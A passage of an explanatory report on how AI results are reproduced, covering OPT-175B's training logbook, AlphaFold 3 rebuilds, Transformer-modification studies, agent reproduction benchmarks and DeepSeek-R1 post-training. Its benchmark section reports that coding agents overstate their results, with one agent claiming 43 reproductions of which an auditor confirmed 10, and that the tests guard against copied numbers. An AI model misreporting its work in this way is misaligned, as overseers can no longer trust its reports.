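EleutherAI may also have stopped at 20 billion parameters partly by choice, since a model of that size is much easier for outside researchers to run. In that case, the model's size doesn't show the limit of EleutherAI's compute. Compute could still have been the main obstacle for most groups, but the evidence for that would then be the cost estimates and the fact that nearly every group that succeeded was rich or had a rich sponsor.

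EleutherAI, too, learned from more than papers. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, told Cottier that the group had already trained several smaller models and had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. She added that the group "probably got a bit lucky". Collins's laser builders had similarly relied on personal contacts.

### What helped them, and what disclosure saved

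Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 first among the things that sped followers up, sponsored compute second and free software for large-scale training third. Interest in GPT-3 surged only some time after the paper came out, when people began to post demonstrations made with OpenAI's service. Besides CoreWeave, the sponsors included French research agencies, which contributed about €3 million of computing time to BLOOM, an open model of GPT-3's size. Both large companies and small groups used free tools such as Megatron-LM, which went into Jurassic-1-Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM.

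All nine projects published their hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Cottier estimates that this saves a follower 8% of its total compute cost (1 to 20%). He put the cost of finding good settings from scratch at 16% of the total, then halved it because a follower could have started from the published settings of similar models anyway. For OPT-175B, the saving comes to about $440,000.

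EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings instead of searching for its own. Cottier thinks this saved it about a month, though elsewhere in the study he says two weeks. He estimates that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months (one to six) and Meta by two weeks (one to six). He also estimates that the lack of a ready-made dataset delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks (one to ten). Withholding code thus slowed the poorer group more, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory would predict.

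These are one researcher's guesses, informed by conversations with people who had trained such models. He warns that many of his estimates span a factor of ten. Still, even his highest estimate for hyperparameters, 20%, is small compared with what Meta saved by having newer chips.

### What happened during Meta's training run

Meta released OPT-175B with a 114-page logbook in which its engineers recorded their decisions and failures from day to day. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that the company did this to make it easier for other researchers to build on the work. Few developers had published anything similar, so the logbook is unusually good evidence of what a developer reproducing a model has to work out for itself.

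Susan Zhang, one of the project's leaders, described the project at a workshop in December 2022. According to Teague's notes in *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022), Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 chips for three months. (Cottier's count of 11 also includes people who tested the model.) The engineers calculated that uninterrupted training would take 33 days, which left two months for preparation. They made about ten false starts in the first month.

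A bug in the code that split the model's calculations across chips wasted some of the early runs, according to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*. The team had no time to search thoroughly for good settings, so it tried to stay close to the ones other labs had published. Its first full-scale attempt, run 11, became unstable, and the engineers abandoned it for a new series of runs.

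Training ran from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times and to replace over 100 machines. At each manual restart, they ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the system also restarted itself at least 70 times.

The training error also kept shooting up. The engineers could usually recover by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, and they learned to choose a copy from before certain internal values started growing out of control. Other ideas failed. For example, the engineers switched to a simpler training algorithm, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

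As a result, the settings in the OPT paper's main table don't fully describe the run. The table gives a single peak learning rate, but a separate graph shows that engineers repeatedly adjusted the rate during training. Someone who copied only the table would miss those changes. The GPT-3 paper has a similar table but no logbook, so outsiders can't tell how much intervention that model needed.

*OPT-175B*, a technical reference page, estimates that Meta's cluster spent 52 to 59% of its time on useful training. This assumes that the chips always ran at the highest speed Meta reported. If they often ran slower, the share must have been higher.

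Idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, according to the logbook, as quoted in *Infrastructure and platforms for training*. If that figure covers the whole cluster, 33 days of training with no lost time would have cost about $2 million, which is within Cottier's range for the final run. The 63 days from start to finish would have cost $3.8 million, and the full three months about $5.4 million, close to his figure of $6 million for all compute. The agreement gives some support to his rough multiplier of three.

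According to Teague, Zhang said that many of these problems appeared only at full scale, and that a 66-billion-parameter version was even less stable than the large one. The team had also overlooked a number format that handles extreme values better. Asked about reproducibility, she explained that the engineers had settled most decisions by debate, without a formal series of experiments. Another group could not repeat that process exactly, even with the logbook.

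The next group, which built BLOOM, had an easier time. The model's training error spiked only once, and it recovered quickly. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that one or two chips failed each week and that the team had to intervene less than comparable projects such as OPT. The team had run many smaller experiments beforehand, but it also used different hardware and data, so it isn't clear why training went more smoothly.

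Hardware failures still interrupt large training runs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. The rate per chip was roughly a quarter of OPT-175B's, though the two teams may have counted differently.

Much of this know-how is now easy to find. Foreman (2026) taught it at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States in August 2026, in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*. He planned about 30 minutes on getting a training run started and about 60 on keeping it running, with advice on saving copies and restarting automatically. A newcomer could now learn in an afternoon some of what Meta's engineers learned from months of failures.

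### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in Nature on 8 May 2024. Unlike AlphaFold 2, it also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The paper included pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of the program in near-English, but not the code or the weights. Outsiders could use the model only through a website that limited daily predictions and prohibited commercial use. After more than a thousand scientists protested, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months.

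Several groups rebuilt AlphaFold 3 without waiting for DeepMind to release its code. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in late August 2024 and reported accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's. In September, the American startup Chai Discovery released Chai-1. On PoseBusters, a test of how well a model places small molecules on proteins, Chai-1 succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3.

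DeepMind released its code on 11 November and offered the weights to academics on request. Within days, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, with training code and weights that companies can use freely. They too reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's, and estimated that DeepMind's training had taken about four times as much computing time as theirs. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described its own version, Protenix, in a technical report in January 2025. Most of these scores come from the developers, but outsiders can check them because all four groups released their weights.

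Protenix's developers reported that they had to settle ambiguous steps and correct typographical errors in the pseudocode. These problems didn't stop them the way gaps in the laser papers had stopped Collins's builders. Pseudocode is much closer to a finished program than a circuit diagram is to a finished laser, and the groups could check their predictions against known structures.

Several things probably helped AlphaFold 3's followers move faster than GPT-3's. They needed less compute. DeepMind trained the model on 256 A100 chips for about 20 days, or roughly 5,000 chip-days, while OPT-175B needed about 33,000. They had the data, because structural biologists deposit their results in the public Protein Data Bank. They could also build on AlphaFold 2, whose code DeepMind had published in 2021. And they had a strong motive, since drug companies could not use DeepMind's version.

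All these factors favoured AlphaFold 3's followers, so two cases can't show how much each one mattered. The cases also make followers look more successful than they are, because groups that fail rarely publish. Neither project involved the post-training used to make today's assistants and reasoning models.

By 2026 rivals had matched AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, and perhaps surpassed it. In February ByteDance released a new version of Protenix and reported that it beat AlphaFold 3 on a range of tests, with the same training-data cut-off date for both models. But that month Isomorphic Labs announced a successor that it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a set of especially hard predictions. This time it published the results without explaining how the system works, so rivals have no pseudocode to start from.

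## Experiments on rebuilding published methods

The teams that rebuilt GPT-3 and AlphaFold 3 knew that the originals worked. Teams rebuilding a newly published method are usually less sure, because the only evidence for it is often a comparison that its inventors ran in their own code. A team has to rebuild the method and then find out whether it helps. Controlled experiments can test both steps on dozens of methods at once, but only with models far smaller than frontier models.

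### Do published improvements help in other people's models?

Researchers have proposed many changes to the Transformer since 2017, but few have caught on. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 of them in a single codebase at Google. They started from a Transformer with 223 million parameters and made one change at a time, keeping the training settings fixed and, in nearly all cases, holding either the model's size or its computation roughly equal. They pretrained each version on web text, fine-tuned it on three kinds of language task, and separately trained it to translate English into German.

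Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly small adjustments, such as a different activation function (the simple formula a layer applies to its intermediate values), or made the model larger or slower. Researchers had invented several of the other helpful changes in the codebase the team used, which suggests that a method's success can depend on details of the code around it. Mistakes in rebuilding the methods could also have produced this pattern, so the team asked the inventors of 12 methods to check its code. All six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

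Some of the small adjustments that helped have since become standard. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent, with newer methods and a model more than five times as large. Their baseline included two of those adjustments. They tested 19 changes, although they count 20 modifications because they include the unmodified baseline.

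Every version had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens with the same settings. Zhao and colleagues then averaged each model's accuracy over 12 standard tests of common sense, knowledge and reading. To measure how much luck matters, they trained the baseline three times from different random starting points. It averaged 48.29%, with a standard deviation of 0.208 percentage points. They expressed each change's effect as a multiple of that noise:

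z = (accuracy with the change − baseline accuracy) ÷ standard deviation

For Softpick, a change that sets weak attention weights to zero, z = (49.22 − 48.29) ÷ 0.208 ≈ 4.5. A change with no effect would rarely give a z above 2 or below −2. But across 19 tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. Zhao and colleagues therefore also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests and lowers the p-value threshold to about 0.0026.

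Before the correction, six changes looked better than the baseline, six looked worse, and seven were within the noise. After it, only two still looked better, Softpick and HybridNorm, and five still looked worse. HybridNorm moves some of the normalisation steps, which keep the values inside the network in a steady range.

The team then trained the baseline and 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Three of the 12 failed to train, including HybridNorm. The table gives the main results as differences from the baseline's accuracy, in percentage points.

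| Change | 1.2 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | +0.7 | training failed |
| QK-Norm (normalises queries and keys) | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU (also changes the activation function) | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| HyperConnections (adds a second path between layers) | −2.0 | training failed |
| AttnRes (lets layers draw on all earlier layers) | −6.1 | −6.7 |
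| SSMax (scales attention scores with text length) | −6.2 | training failed |
| Sigmoid attention (scores each token separately) | −16.1 | −18.0 |

HybridNorm failed in all three attempts at the larger size, each time within the first 8% of the run. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of its normalisation, which lets values grow as a network gets deeper. The larger model had 28 layers and the smaller one 24, so a fairly small increase in depth may have been enough to cause the failure. A follower would at least have noticed this problem early, whereas HyperConnections ran for about 40% of its training before it failed.

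The count of two surviving changes depends on the statistical method. The noise estimate comes from only three runs, and a direct comparison of three Softpick runs with three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, which would miss the corrected threshold. The results are more favourable at 3 billion parameters, where all seven promising changes that finished training beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The largest gain came from a combination whose result had been within the noise at 1.2 billion. The team trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky baseline run could have made all seven changes look better than they are. But the smallest gain was more than four times the noise measured at 1.2 billion. Several changes that failed the strict test may therefore offer small, real gains.

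### Why loss can mislead, and why tuning matters

Researchers often judge a new architecture by its validation loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text it has not trained on. Sigmoid attention's loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its accuracy on the 12 tests was 16 points lower. SSMax's loss was 3.0% higher and its accuracy was 6 points lower. AttnRes had about the same drop in accuracy as SSMax, but its loss was 13% above the baseline's, so researchers would have seen the problem from the loss alone.

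One likely reason is that the loss averages over every token, and grammar and nearby words are enough to predict many of them. Some tests depend on finding one word much earlier in the passage. Ordinary attention can do this by putting nearly all its weight on a single token. Tencent's version of sigmoid attention gives each token a separate score between 0 and 1 and divides it by the length of the text. With 1,024 tokens, no token can receive a weight above about 0.001, so it is hard for one word to stand out. Zhao and colleagues similarly attribute Softpick's better result to its discarding weak matches while keeping strong ones.

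A follower who checks a rebuilt method only by its loss could therefore miss a serious fault. But the problem seems concentrated in changes to attention, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that loss is generally useless.

The lack of tuning for each method is harder to judge. Zhao and colleagues tested every change with the baseline's settings, including its learning rate. They argue that tuning would make the results depend on how much effort each method received. But developers have spent years refining settings for the standard design, so using those settings puts a new method at a disadvantage. The team acknowledges that HybridNorm might have succeeded with different settings.

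Narang and colleagues tried tuning one disappointing method, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They tested 25 configurations, and 23 still did worse than the ordinary Transformer, according to Zhao and colleagues. Tuning can help, but a follower may have to pay for many runs to find out whether it does.

Some of the rebuilt methods were also incomplete. Tencent's codebase did not give HyperConnections access to the inputs of each layer, so the team built a simplified version. DeepSeek-V4 uses a form of the same method, but DeepSeek had to add a mathematical constraint to keep training stable. A method that fails when added unchanged to another model may still work for a developer willing to adapt it, and adapting it often requires tacit knowledge.

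Having the complete code makes reproduction much easier. Zhao and colleagues retrained their baseline on Nvidia chips with identical code, data order and settings, and its average accuracy differed from the original's by 0.01 points. Even two runs on the same chips would be expected to differ by more than that, so some of the agreement was luck.

### Do the improvements add up?

A frontier model combines many published methods, and a test of one change at a time can't show whether their benefits overlap. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, examined this at the bank JPMorgan Chase with five ingredients:

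- a mixture of experts;
- Muon, an algorithm for updating the weights;
- a hybrid design that replaces six of eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of the text;
- extra normalisation;
- a gate that controls how much of attention's output passes on.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 uses at least three of these. According to the Qwen team's model card, three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, the fourth uses gated attention, and every layer uses a mixture of experts.

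Five ingredients that can each be on or off make 32 combinations. Sengupta trained a balanced selection of 16, each from two random starting points. The models were tiny, with about 51 million active parameters and 300 million training tokens. Adding experts cut the loss most, by 0.098 on average, followed by Muon (0.051), the hybrid (0.037) and extra normalisation (0.019). The gate made almost no difference on average, although it had cut the loss by 0.019 when it was the only change.

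The gains mostly added up, though some overlapped, and the model with all five ingredients had the lowest loss of the 16. Going by Sengupta's averages, the hybrid cut the loss by about 0.049 with the standard training algorithm but by only 0.024 with Muon. This assumes that interactions among three ingredients are negligible, which the experiment's design can't test. A follower who added up the gains reported in separate papers could therefore overestimate the combined gain.

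The expert models also had about three times as many total parameters, which may explain part of their advantage. Gains from architecture can change with scale, so the ranking may not hold in a frontier model.

Sengupta also found two errors in the code and fixed both before the final runs. One let the model see information from the next token, which produced a very low loss that a less careful team might have reported as a breakthrough. Tests on narrower networks had missed this error because it appeared only at a particular width. The other error made training break down when certain scores became extremely small.

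### Rebuilding results from the paper alone

Skilled engineers rebuilt the methods in these experiments. To find out how much a paper conveys by itself, researchers increasingly use AI agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own. An agent can't visit the original laboratory as Collins's laser builders did, and an experimenter can control what it sees and repeat the test on many papers. However, the agent already has general knowledge of machine learning from its training.

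*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), developed at OpenAI, tests whether AI agents can reproduce 20 papers presented at ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent receives a paper and must write all the code needed to repeat its experiments. It may search the internet but may not look at the authors' code. It also receives clarifications from the authors, so PaperBench doesn't test whether the paper alone is enough. The testers then run the agent's code on a fresh machine to prevent the agent from passing off typed-in numbers as results.

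For each paper, the team and one of the authors wrote a detailed marking scheme. The 20 schemes contain 8,316 items, which ask whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's. A language model grades each item as pass or fail. The score is a weighted average:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the weights w reflect each item's importance and add up to one. An agent can therefore earn substantial credit without reproducing any results.

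In April 2025 the best agent in the main experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, partly because it often stopped early. When the team prevented o1 from stopping early and told it to work step by step, it scored 24.4%.

Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. o1 led at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. Even the humans earned less than half the credit, although they had clarifications from the papers' authors and could use AI assistants. More time might have raised their score, and three papers are too few for a precise comparison.

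### Where the 93% comes from

In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max was reported to score 93.0% on Code-Dev, a lighter version of PaperBench, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. This does not show that the model nearly solved the full test. The score comes from Qwen's model card, which names the lighter version in a footnote. Alibaba (2026) announced that the model had reproduced published experiments and developed methods that outperformed the original papers, but gave no PaperBench score.

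Starace and colleagues created Code-Dev because the full test is expensive. It grades only whether the code looks correct, without running it to check whether it produces the paper's results. In 2025, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test with the same agent setup. The two scores were only weakly correlated across papers (r = 0.48), and the team recommended Code-Dev only as a rough first indication.

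Qwen3.8-Max's 93.0% should therefore be compared with o1's 43.4%, not with the 21.0% from the full test. The improvement is still large, and it isn't limited to Alibaba's model. Qwen also lists 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The judge and the agent setup have changed since 2025, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Newer models may also have seen the original code in training, since the code for nearly all 20 papers was online.

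There are few recent scores on the full test. Academic work often uses the lighter version too. *ReproAgent* (2026), which describes a system for turning papers into code, is one example. The 93% score is good evidence that agents can write code that looks like what a paper describes, but much weaker evidence that the code would produce the paper's results.

### A test that requires the right number

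Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) at the University of Illinois set a stricter test in *RECLAIM*. They selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference, and chose one number from each that an agent had to reproduce within a stated tolerance. The number came from the cheapest experiment that still supported the paper's main claim. For one paper, the agent had to reach an accuracy of about 79.42% in classifying satellite images.

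The agents received whatever the authors had released, plus an amount of computing time that varied by paper, up to 96 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. A language model then traced every reported number to the run that produced it, and any number copied from the paper scored zero.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best agent overall, reproduced:

- 14 of 34 papers (41%) whose authors had released code, data and weights;
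- 9 of 33 (27%) that came without weights, so that the agent had to train the model;
- 4 of 33 (12%) that came without code, so that it had to write the method from the description.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did slightly better on the last group, with 5 of 33 (15%). The difference between 41% and 12% is too large to put down to chance, but the difference between 41% and 27% could be due to chance.

These figures don't isolate the effect of withholding code, because each group contains different papers. Authors choose what to release, and papers without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons. Hiding parts of the code for the same paper would be a cleaner test. Salunkhe and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, AutoExperiment, that does this, but it covers only four papers.

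The agents failed on most papers even when they had all the materials. Older tests make this task look easier. In CORE-Bench, for example, agents rerun released code. The top score on its hardest tasks was 21% in 2024, but a late-2025 model reached 78%, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). However, CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code was known to work, while RECLAIM's agents had to install each paper's software themselves, on chips that some of it did not support. When several models had been released, the agents also sometimes tested the wrong one.

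When agents had to rebuild a method, their most common mistake was to implement it without checking any part against the paper's numbers. This was the main failure in 63 of 400 runs across all four agents. In another 76 runs, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but missed the target. Some of these misses may be due to problems in the paper or random variation, and Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions to compare them with.

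Humans have done better, though under different rules. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort by the researcher Raff, who reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code.

Agents' own reports of success are unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only 10 of its runs. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a workflow meant to prevent false reports, in which agents keep evidence for each target and must pass checks before marking it as matched.

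Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* tried the same thing on a much larger scale, inviting the public to use coding agents to reproduce the major claims of every paper at that year's conference. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266 papers (12%) counted as fully reproduced. Full reproduction was a demanding standard because there were about 16 claims per paper. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper.

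### Why one test gives 93% and another 12%

Most of the gap probably comes from the grading. Code-Dev gives partial credit for code that nobody runs, while RECLAIM requires one correct number from a finished experiment. Suppose a reproduction has k steps, and an agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

average credit = p

chance of getting everything right = pᵏ

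If each step independently has a 93% chance of being right, the average credit is 93%, but the chance of getting every step right is 48% for 10 steps and 11% for 30. Real mistakes aren't independent, and some don't affect the final number, so this only illustrates how the two scores can be so far apart.

Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPERBENCHX*, provide a more direct comparison because they graded the same attempts for both partial credit and full reproduction. They gave agents 93 papers, mostly from sciences such as photonics and chemistry, and reran every submission from scratch. Qwen3.8-Max earned 47% of the available credit on average but passed the 90% threshold for full reproduction on only 5% of the papers. Across all ten agents, scores were higher for setting up experiments (63%) and running them (62%) than for showing that the results supported the paper's claim (43%).

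The choice of agent probably explains less of the gap. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a close relative of RECLAIM's best agent, did about as well as Qwen3.8-Max on *PAPERBENCHX*, where it earned 45% of the credit and fully reproduced 8% of the papers. The two might differ more on machine-learning papers. Salunkhe and colleagues left Claude, GPT and Gemini out of RECLAIM because of their cost, so its results understate what the strongest agents can do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on *PAPERBENCHX*, earning 59% of the credit and fully reproducing 14% of the papers.

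Computing budgets can't explain the gap either. Qwen gave its agents at most 12 hours per attempt, and Code-Dev doesn't require agents to run experiments. More computing time would have done little for RECLAIM's agents, which used only 29% of their generous allowances, on average, when they failed. On the papers with the largest allowance, they used about 6% and succeeded once in 48 attempts.

### How far these tests are from a frontier model

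The experiments in these papers are tiny compared with a frontier training run. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so RECLAIM's largest allowance comes to at most:

96 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 30,000 times RECLAIM's largest computing allowance. Tencent's runs at 3 billion parameters used about as much computation as that allowance, and PaperBench's experiments were often smaller still. PaperBench's testers let each agent's code run for up to 12 hours, but it finished in five and a half minutes on average.

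The tests therefore miss problems that appear only in large models or on thousands of chips. Meta's engineers ran into many of these while training OPT-175B, and HybridNorm's failure shows that even a modest increase in size can cause one. The tests also leave out the difficulty of getting data. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers that relied on inaccessible datasets, but frontier developers rarely release their training text.

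In other ways the tests are harder than the task facing a company that wants to match a frontier model. Such a company has experienced engineers, working code from its earlier models and months to correct mistakes. It can also settle for similar performance by another method, while RECLAIM's agents had to reproduce a particular number.

Such a company may still lack intermediate results to check its work against. When RECLAIM's successful agents had to rebuild a method, they compared the rebuilt part with a figure in the paper before spending computing time on the full experiment. If a developer publishes only its model's final benchmark scores, rivals have no comparable results for testing the parts they rebuild.

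## Attempts to reproduce the training that finishes a model

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. The company released the weights and an outline of the training but did not release the data or the full training code. Over the following months many groups tried to reproduce the result, and several published their own code and data. These attempts are good evidence of how much of post-training other groups can rebuild from a paper, though most of the attempts concern mathematics.

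### How post-training works

Most recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token, much as it learned to predict web text in pretraining. The result depends heavily on the examples. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-R1* that answers written by people often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model could usefully learn.

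Many requests have no single right answer, and it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore also train on preferences. In the classic method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The main model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on people's choices.

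Other tasks have answers that a program can check, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known number or running code against its tests. For these tasks developers need only questions and a checker, because the model works out how to reach the answer by trial and error.

DeepSeek did this with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a checker gives each one a reward. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the group:

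advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If three of the four answers were right, each right answer would get 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a rare success or a rare failure has the largest effect. If all four were right or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

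GRPO also limits how far one round of training can move the model. For each token, it divides the new probability by the old one to get a ratio ρ, and then maximises:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here A is the advantage, and "clip" keeps the ratio within the given range. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a good token is 1.2 times as likely as before. The original version also subtracts a small penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model.

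The older algorithm PPO needs another network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. Guo and colleagues compared the two on a mathematics task. With one setting at 0.95, the value most public code uses, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but it nearly matched GRPO when they changed the setting to 1. Someone trying to reproduce the work with the default could easily have concluded that PPO doesn't work.

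### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 on 12 September 2024. On AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% on average.

OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason in writing, and that results improved with more of this training and more thinking time. It did not disclose the algorithm, training data or model size. It also hid o1's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary instead, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

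Three months later, researchers at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published their best guess at the method in *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). They correctly put reinforcement learning at the centre, but expected search to play an important role too. In search, a system explores many possible lines of reasoning, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did with moves in Go. They also discussed ways to reward individual steps of an argument.

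DeepSeek's R1 showed that a simpler method was enough. DeepSeek sampled complete answers and, for reasoning problems, rewarded little more than a correct result in the right format. OpenAI may have trained o1 differently, so R1 doesn't reveal how o1 works. Followers mainly learned from DeepSeek's paper which of the many plausible components they could leave out.

DeepSeek first made R1-Zero, which it trained from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, the company went back to the base model and added more stages:

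1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. People and language models had rewritten R1-Zero's correct solutions to produce them.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with a small reward for keeping to one language.
3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were correct solutions sampled from the stage 2 model, and the rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.
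4. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of checkable problems and general requests, with reward models judging helpfulness and safety.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after every stage. The table shows three of their tests, all scored out of 100. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model compares the tested model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model.

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) |
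|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 12.2 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 6.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 44.8 | 62.1 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 53.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was nearly as good at mathematics as the finished R1, but it did poorly on general requests and code editing. The last stage of R1's training raised its AlpacaEval score by 25 points and its AIME score by fewer than 2. A rival that reproduces only R1-Zero's mathematics results has therefore skipped most of the work that made R1 a good assistant.

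The AlpacaEval gain may be somewhat inflated. To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its own V3 model compare pairs of answers, using a judging prompt from ArenaHard, another test judged by a language model. The last stage may partly have taught R1 to write answers that language models rate highly. But R1 also did well in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on two answers without knowing which models wrote them. A week after its release, it shared first place with o1 and a Gemini model in the ranking adjusted for style.

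All this training was cheap. Guo and colleagues report that it took 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and creating fine-tuning examples took 5,000. The total excludes salaries, earlier experiments on a smaller model, and the base model, which cost DeepSeek about 19 times as much to train.

### What DeepSeek left out

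*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the attempts to reproduce R1. According to the survey, DeepSeek had not released the data or settings for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It was also unclear which reward design worked best.

DeepSeek later published a longer version of its paper that adds many of the training settings, including learning rates, batch sizes and the length limits on answers. It also describes the problems used for reinforcement learning, among them 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in science and 17,000 from programming contests. But it gives only a few examples, so anyone reproducing the work still has to assemble their own collection.

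Mathematics problems with known answers are easy to find. The survey lists public collections with up to 773,000 of them, but their quality varies. Many collections draw on the same sources, and some contain problems from MATH-500, a standard test. Zhang and colleagues compared nine fine-tuning datasets, and only two had reports that described a proper check for overlap with test problems.

### What it took to match DeepSeek's score

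*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2025), from a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, provides the best measurement of how much the missing details mattered. The team applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 on AIME 2024 from a similar experiment on the same base model. With plain GRPO, the team's model scored only 30.

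The team then made four changes, one of which has two parts. Each row of the table adds a change to those above it.

| Training method | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | 2 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 | 3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | 1 |
| Replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 | 8 |

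The two changes for long answers are parts of a single technique, overlong reward shaping. Plain GRPO treated an answer that ran into the length limit as a failure, even if the reasoning had been sound up to that point. The team first ignored such answers, then added a gentler penalty that rises linearly from zero at 16,384 tokens to one point at 20,480.

In early experiments, the model's answers to some questions became nearly identical, which left it little to learn from. Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 kept the answers varied. Under the old limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise to at most 0.012 in one round of training, so unlikely tokens gained probability slowly, while a token already at 0.9 had no effective limit.

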